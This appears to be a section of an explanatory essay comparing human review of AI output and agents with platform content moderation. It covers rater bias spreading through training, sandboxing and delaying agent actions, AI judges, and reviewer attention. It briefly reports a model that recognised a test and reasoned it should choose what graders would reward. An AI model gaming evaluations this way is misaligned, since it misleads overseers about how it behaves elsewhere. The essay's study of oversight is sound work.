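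OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins among the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. Training on a model's own earlier answers can pass on a habit. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The original preference may have come from an automated reward rather than from people, but a bias in preference labels could spread the same way. A habit of sounding too certain would also be much harder to trace than the goblins, which OpenAI could find by searching for the word.

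An error that raters share is more like a bad platform rule than one moderator's mistake, because it affects every similar case. The rule that kept blackface videos online, for example, applied to all such videos. But moderators could read that rule and argue against it, while raters can share a preference for flattery that nobody has written down. Consistent errors in AI review are therefore more damaging and harder to notice than most moderation errors.

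A model's errors can be quicker to correct than moderators' errors once someone notices them. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours. A platform whose moderators have misapplied a rule for months has to retrain them and find the old decisions. But restoring a model doesn't undo the advice it has already given, and users may have acted on it.

### What reviewers can do with a model but not with a user

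Developers can ask a model to answer the same request many times. OpenAI traced the goblins in its model's answers partly by comparing answers to the same task that did and didn't mention the creatures. Højmark and colleagues could give two copies of one model opposite beliefs and compare what they did. A platform can't ask a user to rewrite a post a hundred times, or find out what the same user would have posted with different beliefs.

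Developers can also give a model as many tests as they like, though a capable model may recognise them. Højmark and colleagues published an example in which a model reasoned that it should choose what the users preferred because graders would reward that. A good result on an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

Reviewers can often prevent harm from agents before it happens, whereas platforms publish most posts before anyone checks them. A developer can run an agent in an isolated environment, where it can change only copies of files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's outgoing actions until the whole set has passed a check. Such delays are less practical for chatbots, because their users expect an immediate answer.

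Undoing an agent's mistakes is less reliable than preventing them. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that returning the agents to their state just before the first error would have been enough to fix only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. An agent that returns to an earlier state may also repeat a payment it has already made, and nobody can take back an email it has sent.

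A second model can take over some of the routine checking, as Anthropic's classifier does for permission prompts. In about 60 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but none of the agents acted on it. Wang and colleagues suggest having separate AI judges read this evidence. A judge that relies on the same faulty source as the agent would probably repeat its mistake, so it needs information the agent did not use.

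These figures are estimates of what might have helped. A separate copy of Anthropic's Claude analysed each run, and the researchers did not test the proposed safeguards. Even so, AI review is easier than moderation because people can repeat, isolate and delay a model's work. It is easier still when a program or a database can show whether the result is right.

### Ordinary work and limited attention

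Most AI output is not disturbing, so the findings on trauma apply mainly to safety raters, red-teamers and others who regularly see violent or sexual material. Most AI review should therefore be less distressing than moderation.

The findings on attention apply much more widely. In the coding study, a visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were harder than others, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

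Users of AI agents have their own work to finish, so they may also choose to pay less attention. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Others said they checked less when little was at stake. This can be a sensible use of time. But if a user skips a check because they misjudged the risk, a break won't fix the problem, though it might help a tired moderator.

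Rotating reviewers may help more with lapses in attention than with trauma, since it may only spread the same trauma over more people. If fresh reviewers catch more than tired ones, rotation could reduce the total number of misses. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both breaks and rotation for people who oversee agents. Reviewers would still have to be rotated to work they are qualified to judge.

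Employers who track how active reviewers are, as those of some African moderators did, could easily mistake careful work for inactivity. In the coding study, participants who fixed a hidden fault spent 62% of their time not typing and took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 43% and 5.8 minutes for those who left it in place. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the fault, but a company that rewarded speed or constant activity could still penalise its most careful reviewers.
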